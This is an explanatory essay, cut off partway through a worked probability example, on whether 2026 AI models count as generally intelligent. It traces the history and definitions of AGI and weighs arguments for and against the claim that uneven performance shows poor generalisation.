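# Do current AI systems have general intelligence? Uneven performance, generalisation and the definitions of AGI

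## What is being asked when people say AI is generally intelligent

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can take on many different kinds of task. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* contrasts this with programs for chess, medical diagnosis or driving, which show intelligence only within their own domain. Researchers have never agreed on how broad or how strong a system's abilities must be to count as AGI. Newspapers covered the disagreement in September 2026 because two of the industry's best-known executives said that AGI was here.

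On 3 September OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra. Reporters at the briefing asked its president, Greg Brockman, whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI. "I think it might be about this model," he answered, and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". *Jensen Huang Declares “AGI Has Arrived”* (Duprey, 2026) quotes the full post, in which Huang also mentions the roughly 100,000 Nvidia processors behind Astra and the 400,000 coming next.

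Neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out within days. Both had also been vaguer on other occasions. On an earnings call on 26 August, Duprey reports, Huang said that "for many tasks" AGI already existed, then called such milestones "kind of senseless". He had already declared AGI in March, based on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw; TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (2026) treats both declarations as salesmanship. Brockman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the model before Astra, Astra itself or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". His colleagues gave other answers. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on a Chinese technology site, notes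 that about a week earlier OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company was not quite there, while its chief research officer, Mark Chen, had put it 80% of the way.

Huang has a commercial interest in his claim because he sells the chips, but he could still be right. Nobody can check the two statements as they stand, and the critics who answered them raised different objections. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age, in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), that he was confident Astra would fail at trivial things "that an eight-year-old can do", which is a prediction somebody could test. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told the same magazine that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra against, an objection that more testing would not resolve.

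### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which warns that new technologies could set off an arms race. Hardly anyone noticed the phrase, which Gubrud used for AI that would match or outdo the human brain in speed and complexity, could learn general knowledge and reason with it, and could serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind.

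A group of AI researchers came up with the term again a few years later. Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad capabilities "at the human level and beyond" and could not settle on a title. "Real AI" seemed too provocative because narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense, as he explained in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). "Strong AI" would have implied that everyone else's work was weak, and philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Goertzel asked friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel thought the name lacked "a certain pizazz" but used it. He liked that it echoed the "g factor", the quantity that psychologists associate with IQ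 tests. Gubrud said in an online discussion around 2005 that he had used the term first. According to Huxiu, Legg remembers the group wondering who Gubrud was.

These researchers used the word "general" to distinguish AGI from narrow programs. They expected machines to overtake people eventually, but Goertzel regards the human level as "an arbitrary point" on the way. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, argues that people have since come to conflate generality with superhuman intelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told him that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, or even consciousness. Current definitions support this to some extent. TechSpot, for example, uses the term for a system that does "virtually anything at least as well as a human", which no single human does.

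The idea people first associate with the term has shifted, but the term has included both breadth and strength since its first years. Gubrud's systems already had to "rival or surpass" the brain, and Goertzel and Pennachin's book discussed intelligence beyond the human level from the start.

Money also influenced how AGI was defined. OpenAI's charter defines it as autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", and Huxiu traces the term's history in the company's contract with Microsoft. Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology if OpenAI's board declared AGI, but the contract did not define the term. In 2023 the companies added a trigger based on profit of about $100 billion. In October 2025 they added a panel of experts to check any declaration. In April 2026 they replaced the triggers with fixed dates. By September, then, nothing in the contract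 depended on whether AGI had been reached, and Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" in remarks from the briefing reproduced in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

### How wide and how good

A system's generality is the range of things it can do, and its level is how well it does them. Musser illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator and the first large language models. The calculator is superhuman but narrow, since it multiplies ten-digit numbers faster than any person but can only do arithmetic. The first large language models were general but barely articulate. They could attempt a poem, a translation, a sum or an account of a battle, but often did it poorly. A conference paper by Goertzel formally defines "generality of intelligence" separately from "degree of intelligence", and DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework also separates breadth from performance.

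Range and level are harder to separate in practice, because counting the kinds of task a system can do requires deciding how well it must do them. If a relevant attempt is enough, the early language model covers nearly everything that people can put in writing. If the work must match a competent adult's, the model's range is very small. If it must match the best specialist's in each field, no human being is general either. This largely explains how AGI can have arrived several years ago by some older definitions, as Musser observes, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

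The question also depends on what counts as one system. A language model can hand its arithmetic to a calculator program, and it seems fussy not to credit the model with the result. The AGI Society raises a harder case. Within days of the September statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it. Counting a company's models as one system gives a wider range of abilities than any one of them has.

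### How a language model is trained and used

Astra and its rivals are large language models, and whether they generalise is hard to discuss without some idea of how developers make them. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment as the work that went into the model.

In pre-training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word (strictly, each word fragment) that might come next. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, to make that word slightly more probable. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Predicting well takes more than grammar. For example, to finish a sentence about when the tide will turn, a model needs something that functions as knowledge of tides. In reinforcement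 learning, the model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing code, and the training program adjusts the weights according to the score for each attempt. Alignment is the part of training that aims to keep the model's behaviour within what its makers and users intend.

After release, developers normally keep a model's weights fixed while people use it. The model receives the user's question, any documents and the conversation so far as text, then writes its reply piece by piece, often after some written reasoning. When used as an agent, it can also click, type and run programs, and it receives the results as further input. It loses what it worked out in one session unless it, or the software around it, saves a note and includes it in the input to a later session.

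People disagree about whether this counts as learning. Brockman's interviewer at Stratechery suggested that AGI might mean a model that can learn continuously. Brockman replied that whether memory sits in the weights or in a "scratchpad" is a detail, and that what matters to him is whether the system can learn from its user and adapt.

Because AI models are trained on so much text, a right answer alone does not show how a model reached it. The model may have seen that problem or a near copy in training, or it may have learned a method that also works on problems unlike any it has seen.

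### Generalisation, unevenness, coherence and balance

A person or AI system generalises when they do well on cases that differ from those they were trained on. For example, someone who learned to drive in a small hatchback has generalised if they can also drive a hired van in the rain. The new case may differ slightly, like a sum with a few numbers changed, or greatly, like a game whose rules nobody has explained. Saying that a system "generalises" therefore means little unless the speaker adds from what and to what.

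Performance is uneven, or "jagged", when a system does well on some tasks but fails at others that people find similar or easier. A bookkeeper would be uneven in this sense if she could close a company's accounts without error but couldn't split a restaurant bill. The term describes a pattern of scores, not its cause. The failures might come from an inability to generalise, but they can have other causes. For example, a model that reads images badly will fail a visual puzzle that it could have solved in words.

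Cross-task coherence means that ability on one task carries over to closely related ones, so that answers, explanations and actions fit together. A driver who can explain who gives way at a roundabout will normally give way there, and will notice when another car doesn't. If a learner recited the rule perfectly and then pulled out into traffic, the examiner would start to doubt that the learner understood it.

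Balance across domains means having no very weak area of ability, which is different from coherence. A pupil with top marks in mathematics and a fail in French lacks balance, though their work in mathematics may be entirely consistent. Another pupil might pass every subject and still give answers that contradict each other from one question to the next. A teacher can see imbalance in a table of marks by subject, but has to test the same piece of understanding in more than one way to find incoherence.

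### Informal criteria and formal definitions

People also differ in how precisely they define what they are looking for. An informal criterion, such as Walsh's eight-year-old, is a test of generality stated in conversation, an essay or a challenge, without a full scoring rule. A formal definition states the tasks or environments, gives a rule for scoring them and usually sets a threshold. It also has to specify whether a high score in one domain can compensate for a low score in another. Averaging the scores allows this, but requiring the system to pass every domain does not.

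OpenAI's charter sentence offers only an informal criterion, in the terms used here, because it refers to "most" work without listing the work or giving a way to score it. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". In Information Age, Johnson asks of that wording which humans, in which environments, and with what tools and memory, and the same questions apply to the charter. The profit trigger in the Microsoft contract was precise enough for an accountant to apply, but a company might earn $100 billion from a very narrow product.

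A critic can always move an informal criterion, because there will be another trivial task to try once the system manages the last one. A formal test is fixed, but a system may pass it without persuading anyone, including the test's makers, that it is generally intelligent. The ARC Prize Foundation, for example, said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, even though Astra had nearly saturated its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in one of two set-ups. The AGI Society states that no generally accepted empirical test exists, and Walsh suspects that the G in AGI means there will never be a single test.

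### The main positions

Johnson argues that the term has no meaning steady enough to support a verdict either way. Goertzel holds that no real-world intelligence is totally general, though some systems are more general than others. DeepMind's recent framework compares a system with ordinary people on each of ten cognitive abilities, and Huxiu reports that today's models do better than people on some and worse on others. François Chollet, who designed the original ARC test, equates intelligence with efficiently learning what the system has not been taught. Other critics point to systems failing at tasks similar to ones they can do, and take this as a sign that the systems do not generalise and are not coherent. Agüera y Arcas considers breadth sufficient and says AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do.

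## The case that current systems are already generally intelligent

Agüera y Arcas first made his argument in print in October 2023, almost three years before OpenAI released Astra. He and Peter Norvig, co-author of the best-known AI textbook, published *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* in the magazine Noema. Earlier AI programs each did the job they were built for. The language models of 2023 could discuss almost any topic, attempt many kinds of task, work in several languages and sometimes handle images as well as text. Users could also teach a model something in the prompt. Given the definition of a made-up word, or three examples of an unfamiliar format, a model can often continue correctly without any change to its weights. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig held that this open-endedness is what makes an intelligence general.

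Agüera y Arcas and Norvig knew that the language models they called AGI invented citations and got simple sums wrong. They compared the models to ENIAC, the American computer of 1945, which was slow and unreliable but counts as the first general-purpose electronic computer because its operators could program it for many different calculations. Microsoft researchers had made a similar claim a few months earlier in their "Sparks" paper, in which GPT-4 solved novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) traces the explicit claim that language models show a form of general intelligence to that paper. When Agüera y Arcas restated his view to Musser in 2026, the models he counted as AGI were much weaker than GPT-4.

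The ENIAC comparison separates the range of tasks a system can do from how well it does them, but it is less helpful for explaining what makes a language model general. A general-purpose computer is by definition one that can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. In the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran points out that Alan Turing had this clear idea of universality for computation, but doubts that Turing would have applied it to intelligence. Nobody has proved anything equivalent about language models. They can attempt any task a user can put into words, but that is a much weaker property.

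### The argument in Nature

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* is a commentary published in Nature in February 2026 by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They think any exact threshold would be arbitrary, so they reason from clear cases: people have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator doesn't. Erika Johnson, who wrote about the commentary for the University of California, explains that they look for breadth, meaning ability across mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, meaning strong rather than superficial performance in those areas.

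Next they reject several requirements for general intelligence. They argue that it can't require perfection, because experts make mistakes in their own subjects. It can't require universality, because nobody can do every cognitive task. No person could control eight arms independently, for example, as an octopus can. It doesn't require likeness to a human being, because people would call an alien intelligent if it talked to them by radio, even if it had no body. It also doesn't require superintelligence, which people don't have and which Chen, like Musser, thinks is often confused with general intelligence.

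The main step in the argument draws on how people judge each other. We infer that someone understands from what they say and how they solve problems, without looking inside their head. No single test decides the matter, but the evidence accumulates. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the explanation that best accounts for the facts. If a new colleague talks sensibly about history, fixes the printer and spots the error in a budget, general intelligence explains this better than luck or hidden notes. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models and conclude that "we are observing AGI of a high degree".

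Chen and colleagues arranged the evidence in three levels of increasing difficulty. The lowest is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and must decide which is the person. In a study at the University of California San Diego in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. The expert level includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues thought the best models of February 2026 had reached the first two levels, and that the third was unnecessary for general intelligence because hardly anyone reaches it.

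The expert level matters most to this argument, because the Turing test is easy to game. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus recall in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman reportedly passed it by exploiting conversational cues and gullible judges. Anyone who talked to Goostman for an afternoon could see how little it could do, which isn't true of a model that wins olympiad medals and also drafts contracts.

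The starting definition is also a problem. Daniel Story notes on Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues define AGI by the tasks humans can do, then dismiss the demand for a body as "an anthropocentric bias". But some human tasks involve moving around. An alien on the radio might be very intelligent without being able to do almost everything a person can. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophy blog post, likewise objects that the commentary slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and criticises the question more than the answer. Chen and colleagues could fix this by limiting their claim to tasks a person could do through a screen. That would still be a big claim, but it would no longer cover everything people have meant by AGI.

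### Their answers on generalisation

Chen and colleagues discuss ten objections. Some concern models' lack of a body, a self or independent goals, but the most relevant here concern whether models can deal with anything new.

The best-known objection is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training text without understanding them. On this view, they must fail on truly new problems. Chen and colleagues reply that the evidence increasingly counts against this view, because models have solved new, unpublished mathematical problems and helped prove theorems. This answers anyone who predicted failure on every new problem, but a more careful critic might say that models can fill in between examples they have seen (interpolate) but cannot go beyond them (extrapolate).

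This version is hard to test. One contributor to the discussion at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* explains that when data have very many dimensions, almost any new input lies outside the region enclosed by the training examples, so nearly everything a network does with new inputs counts as extrapolation. Also, no one can say what the distribution of a large part of the internet looks like. The contributor cites research on how models pick up a pattern that first appears in the prompt, which would be hard to describe as interpolation. The contributor suggests asking other questions, such as whether a model implements an identifiable algorithm or represents the world systematically.

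Another objection is that language models lack a model of the world. Chen and colleagues reply that having one only requires the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed. For example, a system that can predict what happens to a picnic if it rains, or if the car won't start, has some model of picnics. Ali Hasan objects on Daily Nous that this conflicts with John Searle's Chinese room argument, which Chen and colleagues do not address. Searle imagined a man who follows a rule book to give sensible replies in Chinese without understanding a word. Even if Searle is wrong, one correct answer about rain doesn't show that a system is coherent across tasks, since it might still plan the picnic as if the day would stay dry.

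The third objection is that children learn concepts from a few examples while models need enormous amounts of text. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who needed ten years to learn is as good a player as one who needed one. They add that the comparison ignores billions of years of evolution, which they liken to pre-training. The point about evolution is fair, though nobody knows how to convert evolutionary history into an equivalent amount of text. The chess example is weaker because it concerns one finished skill. If the slow master then needed ten years for draughts and another ten for bridge, we would start to doubt how general his intelligence was. People judge whether somebody has grasped a principle or only drilled the cases partly by how fast they learn. Elisa Freschi makes a similar point on Daily Nous. She thinks the simplest explanation of the gap is that a baby recognises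 a pattern where a model relies on sheer quantity.

According to Mindplex's *Turing's Ghost in the Machine* (2026), Chen and colleagues regard it as anthropocentric to call a model's intelligence fake because it miscounts the letters in a word while solving a hard bioengineering problem. They also point out that people confidently assert false memories. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and a co-author, partly supports them. If AI has a different profile of strengths from ours, even a very capable system will sometimes fail at obvious tasks, and such an error does not by itself disprove general intelligence. Critics have a stronger case when they point to patterns of such errors rather than a single silly answer on social media.

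### Does the inference work for a machine?

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, accepts that people infer intelligence from behaviour but denies that the same inference works for a computer. On Daily Nous, he compares this to judging fruit in a grocery shop. A quick glance is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but it wouldn't be if he knew that many people had spent years making things that look like fruit and that he might be handling one. Similarly, we know that a talking human has a human brain and grew up among other people, and that engineers built the language model. Maudlin thinks that taking this into account can't be mere prejudice, because ignoring it would be bad reasoning.

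Maudlin also describes a look-up table that lists a suitable reply to every possible conversation. It would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. He accepts that the table would be larger than the visible universe, and uses it only to prove that the right outputs do not guarantee intelligence. Chen and colleagues don't need that guarantee. They say that intelligence is the best explanation of what the models do, and a table that could not exist is not a competing explanation.

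The point about background knowledge is harder for them to answer. When a law graduate passes the bar exam, we assume that she hasn't memorised every past paper and commentary, so we infer that she can apply the law to new facts. We can't assume that of a model, so we can infer less from the same mark. Brian Leiter, who teaches law, mentions research by law professors who found that language models decide cases more like students than like judges. He attributes this to the models' training on written opinions, which often leave out some of the grounds on which judges decide appeals. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* would support only the claim that a model which passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law.

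Nature printed a stronger version of this objection. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, writes that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as two black boxes and compare their outputs, but "this symmetry is fictitious". Nobody fully understands how human minds work, and there is no explanation other than intelligence for what people do. Engineers built language models, however, and know that they work by statistical optimisation for predicting text. Vannacci thinks this is enough to explain the models' behaviour without assuming any intelligence. On this view, to establish AGI, someone would have to show that a system's cognitive behaviour goes beyond what its known mechanism can explain.

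Chen and colleagues could answer that Vannacci confuses knowing how a model was trained with knowing how it works. Engineers know the first, but they can't tell from the weights how the model gets from a question about tides to the right answer. As Bergen has said, "we do not understand why we were successful". "It predicts the next word" describes the model's task but not how the model performs it, just as "it helps the animal survive" doesn't describe what happens in a brain. They could also object that no machine could ever meet Vannacci's standard, since every machine does what its mechanism makes it do, although he says he considers AGI possible in principle. It would also be odd if people became less intelligent as neuroscientists explained more of the brain. This seems a good answer to Vannacci, but it doesn't answer Maudlin, who only says that what we know about a system's origins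 should affect how much we conclude from its behaviour.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus raised another objection in their own letter to Nature, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), which they expanded in the longer essay. They argue that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people from those without, and could then sort new pictures. Quattrociocchi and colleagues don't think this shows abstraction or flexible reasoning. They also describe a study in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched, but people became hesitant when the evidence was thin or contradictory, while the models stayed confident even when the input stated that the evidence was uncertain. They report that on medical cases, models remained accurate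 when key information was missing and became unstable after small changes to the cases.

The medical result is the most damaging of these. If a model still gives the right diagnosis without the information a doctor would need, it probably used some other clue, and its score on the original cases is weak evidence of medical reasoning. But the researchers learned this by giving the models altered questions and looking at the answers, which is the kind of behavioural evidence that Quattrociocchi and colleagues warn against relying on. They can't consistently count failures against general intelligence while refusing to count successes for it. Both sides need better tests, above all ones where a shortcut and real competence would lead to different answers.

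### What the mathematics of autumn 2026 adds

At the start of 2026 sceptics had a reasonable answer to the mathematical evidence. Language models had solved several of the many problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues, citing Terence Tao, said the models had done so by quickly searching and recombining existing techniques. They also said some of the problems had stayed open because few people had looked at them. Researchers who had used AI on the problems largely agreed, saying in a passage quoted on Leiter Reports that the right expert could easily have solved any of them.

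That answer no longer works, given OpenAI's results in mathematics. Its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came in September, and on 6 October it released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. If a widely held assumption in the field is true, the conjecture implies that no efficient algorithm can even slightly improve on the standard approximate methods for many optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 arithmetic steps and no fewer. The result, described in Andreas Maier's (2026) *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, surprised many researchers, who had expected the exponent to be 2.

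Experts had worked on these famous problems for decades. A model that only repeated the opinion in its training text would have favoured 2 over 9/4. The results therefore refute the simple form of the parrot objection, at least for mathematics. They arguably also reach the superhuman level that Chen and colleagues had called unnecessary.

These mathematical results are weaker evidence of breadth. They show wide ability within the field, since fluid equations, the limits of approximation and the computational complexity of multiplication belong to quite different parts of mathematics. But mathematics is unusual because a computer can check a proof line by line. Developers can use such checks to score a model's attempts in training, and a model can discard many failed attempts if it recognises one that works. Nobody can check a treatment plan or a difficult letter to a tenant that way. We might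 still expect a brilliant human mathematician to do well on other intellectual tests, because people's scores on different tests tend to rise and fall together. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* notes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to this research on human testing. Whether AI models' scores are linked in the same way is an empirical question, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns against inferring broad capacities from excellent work on one kind of task.

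The proofs let Chen and colleagues claim a higher level of ability in mathematics, but they add little evidence about other domains. Their argument doesn't depend on mathematics alone, since their expert level also includes creative and practical reasoning. No result as striking as a proof supports the claims about those abilities, and critics have found them easier to dispute.

### Who moved the standard?

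Supporters of the claim often say that critics raise the standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. Critics said chess required intelligence until a computer won, then called the win brute-force calculation. When language models wrote poems and passed law exams, critics called them parrots, as Mindplex recounts. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* makes the same complaint in its title. Chen and colleagues suspect that fear is one motive, which they describe with Turing's phrase "heads in the sand".

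Critics sometimes have good reason to drop a test. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe reported that a student's program of about 960 lines had passed the average human score on some IQ tests. It recognised a few common types of question, such as the missing number in a series, and could do nothing else. The sensible conclusion was that IQ tests don't measure in a program what they measure in a person. Chess was a similar case. But this reasoning depends on the program being narrow, so it's hard to apply to a single model that passes a Turing test, wins olympiad medals and writes working software. Critics who drop several tests because one system passed them all should at least say what result would change their minds. Maudlin does make his standard clear, and he hasn't moved it, because it was never about performance alone. Asked whether a machine's performance could ever be enough by itself, he answered,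 "Just on the basis of the output? No, of course not."

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that AGI's supporters are the ones who changed its definition. They say AGI originally meant flexible competence that carries over to new environments, and that supporters have since replaced this with high scores on benchmarks or a share of paid work. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, and they see no evidence that current systems meet the original standard.

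Both sides assume there was a settled standard to move. Goertzel and Pennachin acknowledge in their book that general intelligence is "not a fully well-defined term" and loosely describe systems that solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that the familiar word creates an illusion of agreement among people who mean very different things by it. Because these descriptions are so loose, supporters and critics can quote them accurately and still disagree about whether current models met the old standard.

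In 2005 the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed the more specific goal of building systems that could learn any of the thousands of jobs that people do. Goertzel adopted this in his 2014 survey of the field as the best target researchers could agree on. A model could win every olympiad and still fall short of it, because Nilsson wanted to know whether a system could learn an unfamiliar job.

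## The case that uneven performance shows missing generalisation

Google DeepMind's models have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the laboratory, still doesn't think they are generally intelligent, because they also get easy questions wrong. Several researchers outside DeepMind have pointed to the same pattern, which they think shows that the models generalise badly and that high scores on hard tests hide this weakness.

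### What the critics have said

Soon after OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and described it as PhD-level, Hassabis said on the All-In podcast that such models are "not PhD intelligences". He said they have some abilities at that level, but that general intelligence means "performing across the board at the PhD level". According to Analytics India Magazine's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis says calling AI PhD Intelligences is ‘Nonsense’*, he added that chatbots make mistakes in counting and high-school maths if a user asks in a certain way, which "shouldn't be possible for a true AGI system". In a 16 December 2025 episode of DeepMind's own podcast, reproduced in Versolexis' *The future of intelligence*, he contrasted olympiad gold with trivial mistakes in logic and poor chess, and said a general intelligence would be "consistent across the board". NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy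 Sums* reports that he made the same point at the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026 and also named continual learning and long-term planning as gaps.

Hassabis has since changed his forecast for AGI more than his view of what current systems lack. In December 2025 he put AGI five to ten years away. *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (24matins, 2026), citing an interview in The Wall Street Journal's magazine, reports that by October 2026 he expected it in 2028 or 2029. In September 2026 he, Shane Legg and the Google executive James Manyika launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI. In their opening essay, quoted in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026), they concede that today's systems fail at some basic tasks but add that "we expect those gaps to be closed soon". *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind* (Developpez)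 reports that the directors still find the technology lacking in consistency and creativity. Legg told the Financial Times that it was premature to declare AGI.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, writes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026) that "for humans, one kind of skill can often predict abilities at similar skills," but says this isn't true of AI. She asks how a model can answer a question perfectly and then struggle with a rewording that means the same to a person. Her explanation is that language models learn by passively predicting text, while people have bodies, want things and act on the world to learn how it works. In a Quanta Magazine interview published on 20 August 2026, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, she discusses why AI doesn't reason as people do and how researchers could measure it better.

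Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, makes the broadest claim. He told Dwarkesh Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview released on 25 November 2025. In his example, a user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model fixes it but introduces a second one. When the user complains about the second bug, the model brings back the first.

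Sutskever wasn't sure why this happens, but he suspected that companies choose reinforcement-learning tasks based on the benchmarks they want to do well on. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, only more so. He has raised $3 billion for a company that plans to take a different approach from its rivals, so he has a commercial reason to criticise their methods, much as Huang has one to praise them.

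Gary Marcus, one of the three signatories of the letter to Nature against Chen and colleagues, was more cautious about Astra. On the day of its release he called it impressive and welcomed signs that it builds symbolic models of unfamiliar environments, an approach he had urged on the field for nearly a decade. "What we don't know is how robust that capability is," Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calling this "THE key question". He raised it again on 7 October, after OpenAI released its large batch of mathematical results. Because OpenAI had not said how it trained the model or how often the model failed, *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) concludes that outsiders have "zero idea of how generalizable the result is outside math". Marcus wrote that the system might be a real step toward AGI, or it might exploit the fact that a computer can check proofs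 and have "no generality whatsoever".

In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) calls this "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it means AGI has arrived, because AGI wouldn't have needed a mathematician to guide it for months. But no mathematician had managed the proof alone either, and the argument is about independence and has little to do with generalisation.

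Sutskever and Mitchell were describing models older than Astra, and newer models may no longer make the mistakes they had in mind. But developers can remove a known mistake by training on it, and that doesn't show that the model will do better on unfamiliar cases. Patel suggested to Sutskever that a company could keep adding training environments, or it could look for a method that lets a model learn in one environment and improve at something else. Even if DeepMind's directors are right that the gaps will soon close, it will matter whether they close through more training environments or through such a method.

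### The argument in steps

None of the four sets the argument out formally, but their reasoning has roughly this shape:

1. A general ability carries over to close neighbours of the tasks on which a system shows it.
2. Current systems fail at close neighbours of tasks they do well.
3. So the abilities behind those successes are not general.

The strength of this argument depends on what "carries over" means. Hassabis sometimes reads it strictly, as when he says that simple mistakes shouldn't be possible for AGI. On that reading a single simple mistake would rule out general intelligence, but Chen and colleagues point out that experts make mistakes too. A more plausible claim is that a general ability usually carries over. The second premise must then be about rates, so critics need to know how often a system fails at the neighbouring tasks compared with the originals.

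The conclusion also applies only to particular abilities. A model could be brittle at arithmetic and still have a general ability to program. To extend the conclusion to the whole system, a critic has to show that most of the abilities that matter are brittle, or that the failures share a cause in the way models learn. Sutskever makes the second argument when he calls poor generalisation "a very fundamental thing".

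Hassabis can reach his verdict with less evidence because, under the definition in the DeepMind Institute's essay, an AGI must have every cognitive ability that the human brain has. A system that lacks even one fails that definition, however well it generalises at everything else. Agüera y Arcas, at the other extreme, could accept both premises and the conclusion and still call the models AGI, since he cares about the range of things they can attempt.

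### Rewording, rules and weak subjects

People call a model incoherent for at least three different reasons, and these don't all support the argument equally well.

One, which both Hassabis and Mitchell mention, is that the model gives different answers when the same question is reworded. This is the most direct evidence of the three because nothing that matters to the answer has changed. However, developers usually set models to generate text partly at random, so a model may also give different answers to the same wording. To show that the rewording caused the difference, a tester has to ask each version many times and compare how often the model gets it right.

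A model can also explain a rule correctly and then break it, like the learner driver at the roundabout. In Sutskever's example of the two bugs, the model agrees that the first bug was a mistake and later puts it back. The model may have learned to talk about the rule without learning to follow it, or it may have lost track of the rule during a long task. A tester could ask it to check its own work. If it finds the mistake immediately, it was able to apply the rule but failed to do so while writing.

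The third is that the model has a weak subject, such as chess in Hassabis's example. This is a lack of balance rather than of coherence, so poor chess is little evidence of whether the model's mathematical ability generalises. Hassabis treats weak chess and sensitivity to rewording as signs of one missing quality, consistency, but a developer could fix one without the other. Training on millions of chess games would probably improve the model's chess and leave it just as sensitive to wording.

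### An invented example with twenty variants

Even a careful count of failures can be hard to interpret. Suppose a model has correctly worked out how many tins of paint a room needs. A tester then writes 20 variants of the problem, changing the size of the room, the order of the facts or the names of the decorators. The same method works for every variant, but the model solves 15 of the 20.

One explanation is that the model has a general ability to solve such problems and rarely slips, so its chance of solving each variant is 0.95. Another is that it matches patterns, and succeeds only when a variant looks enough like something in its training text. Suppose that gives it a chance of 0.60 on each. If the variants are independent of one another, the chance of solving exactly 15 out of 20 at a success rate of p is

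15,504 × p^15 × (1 − p)^5

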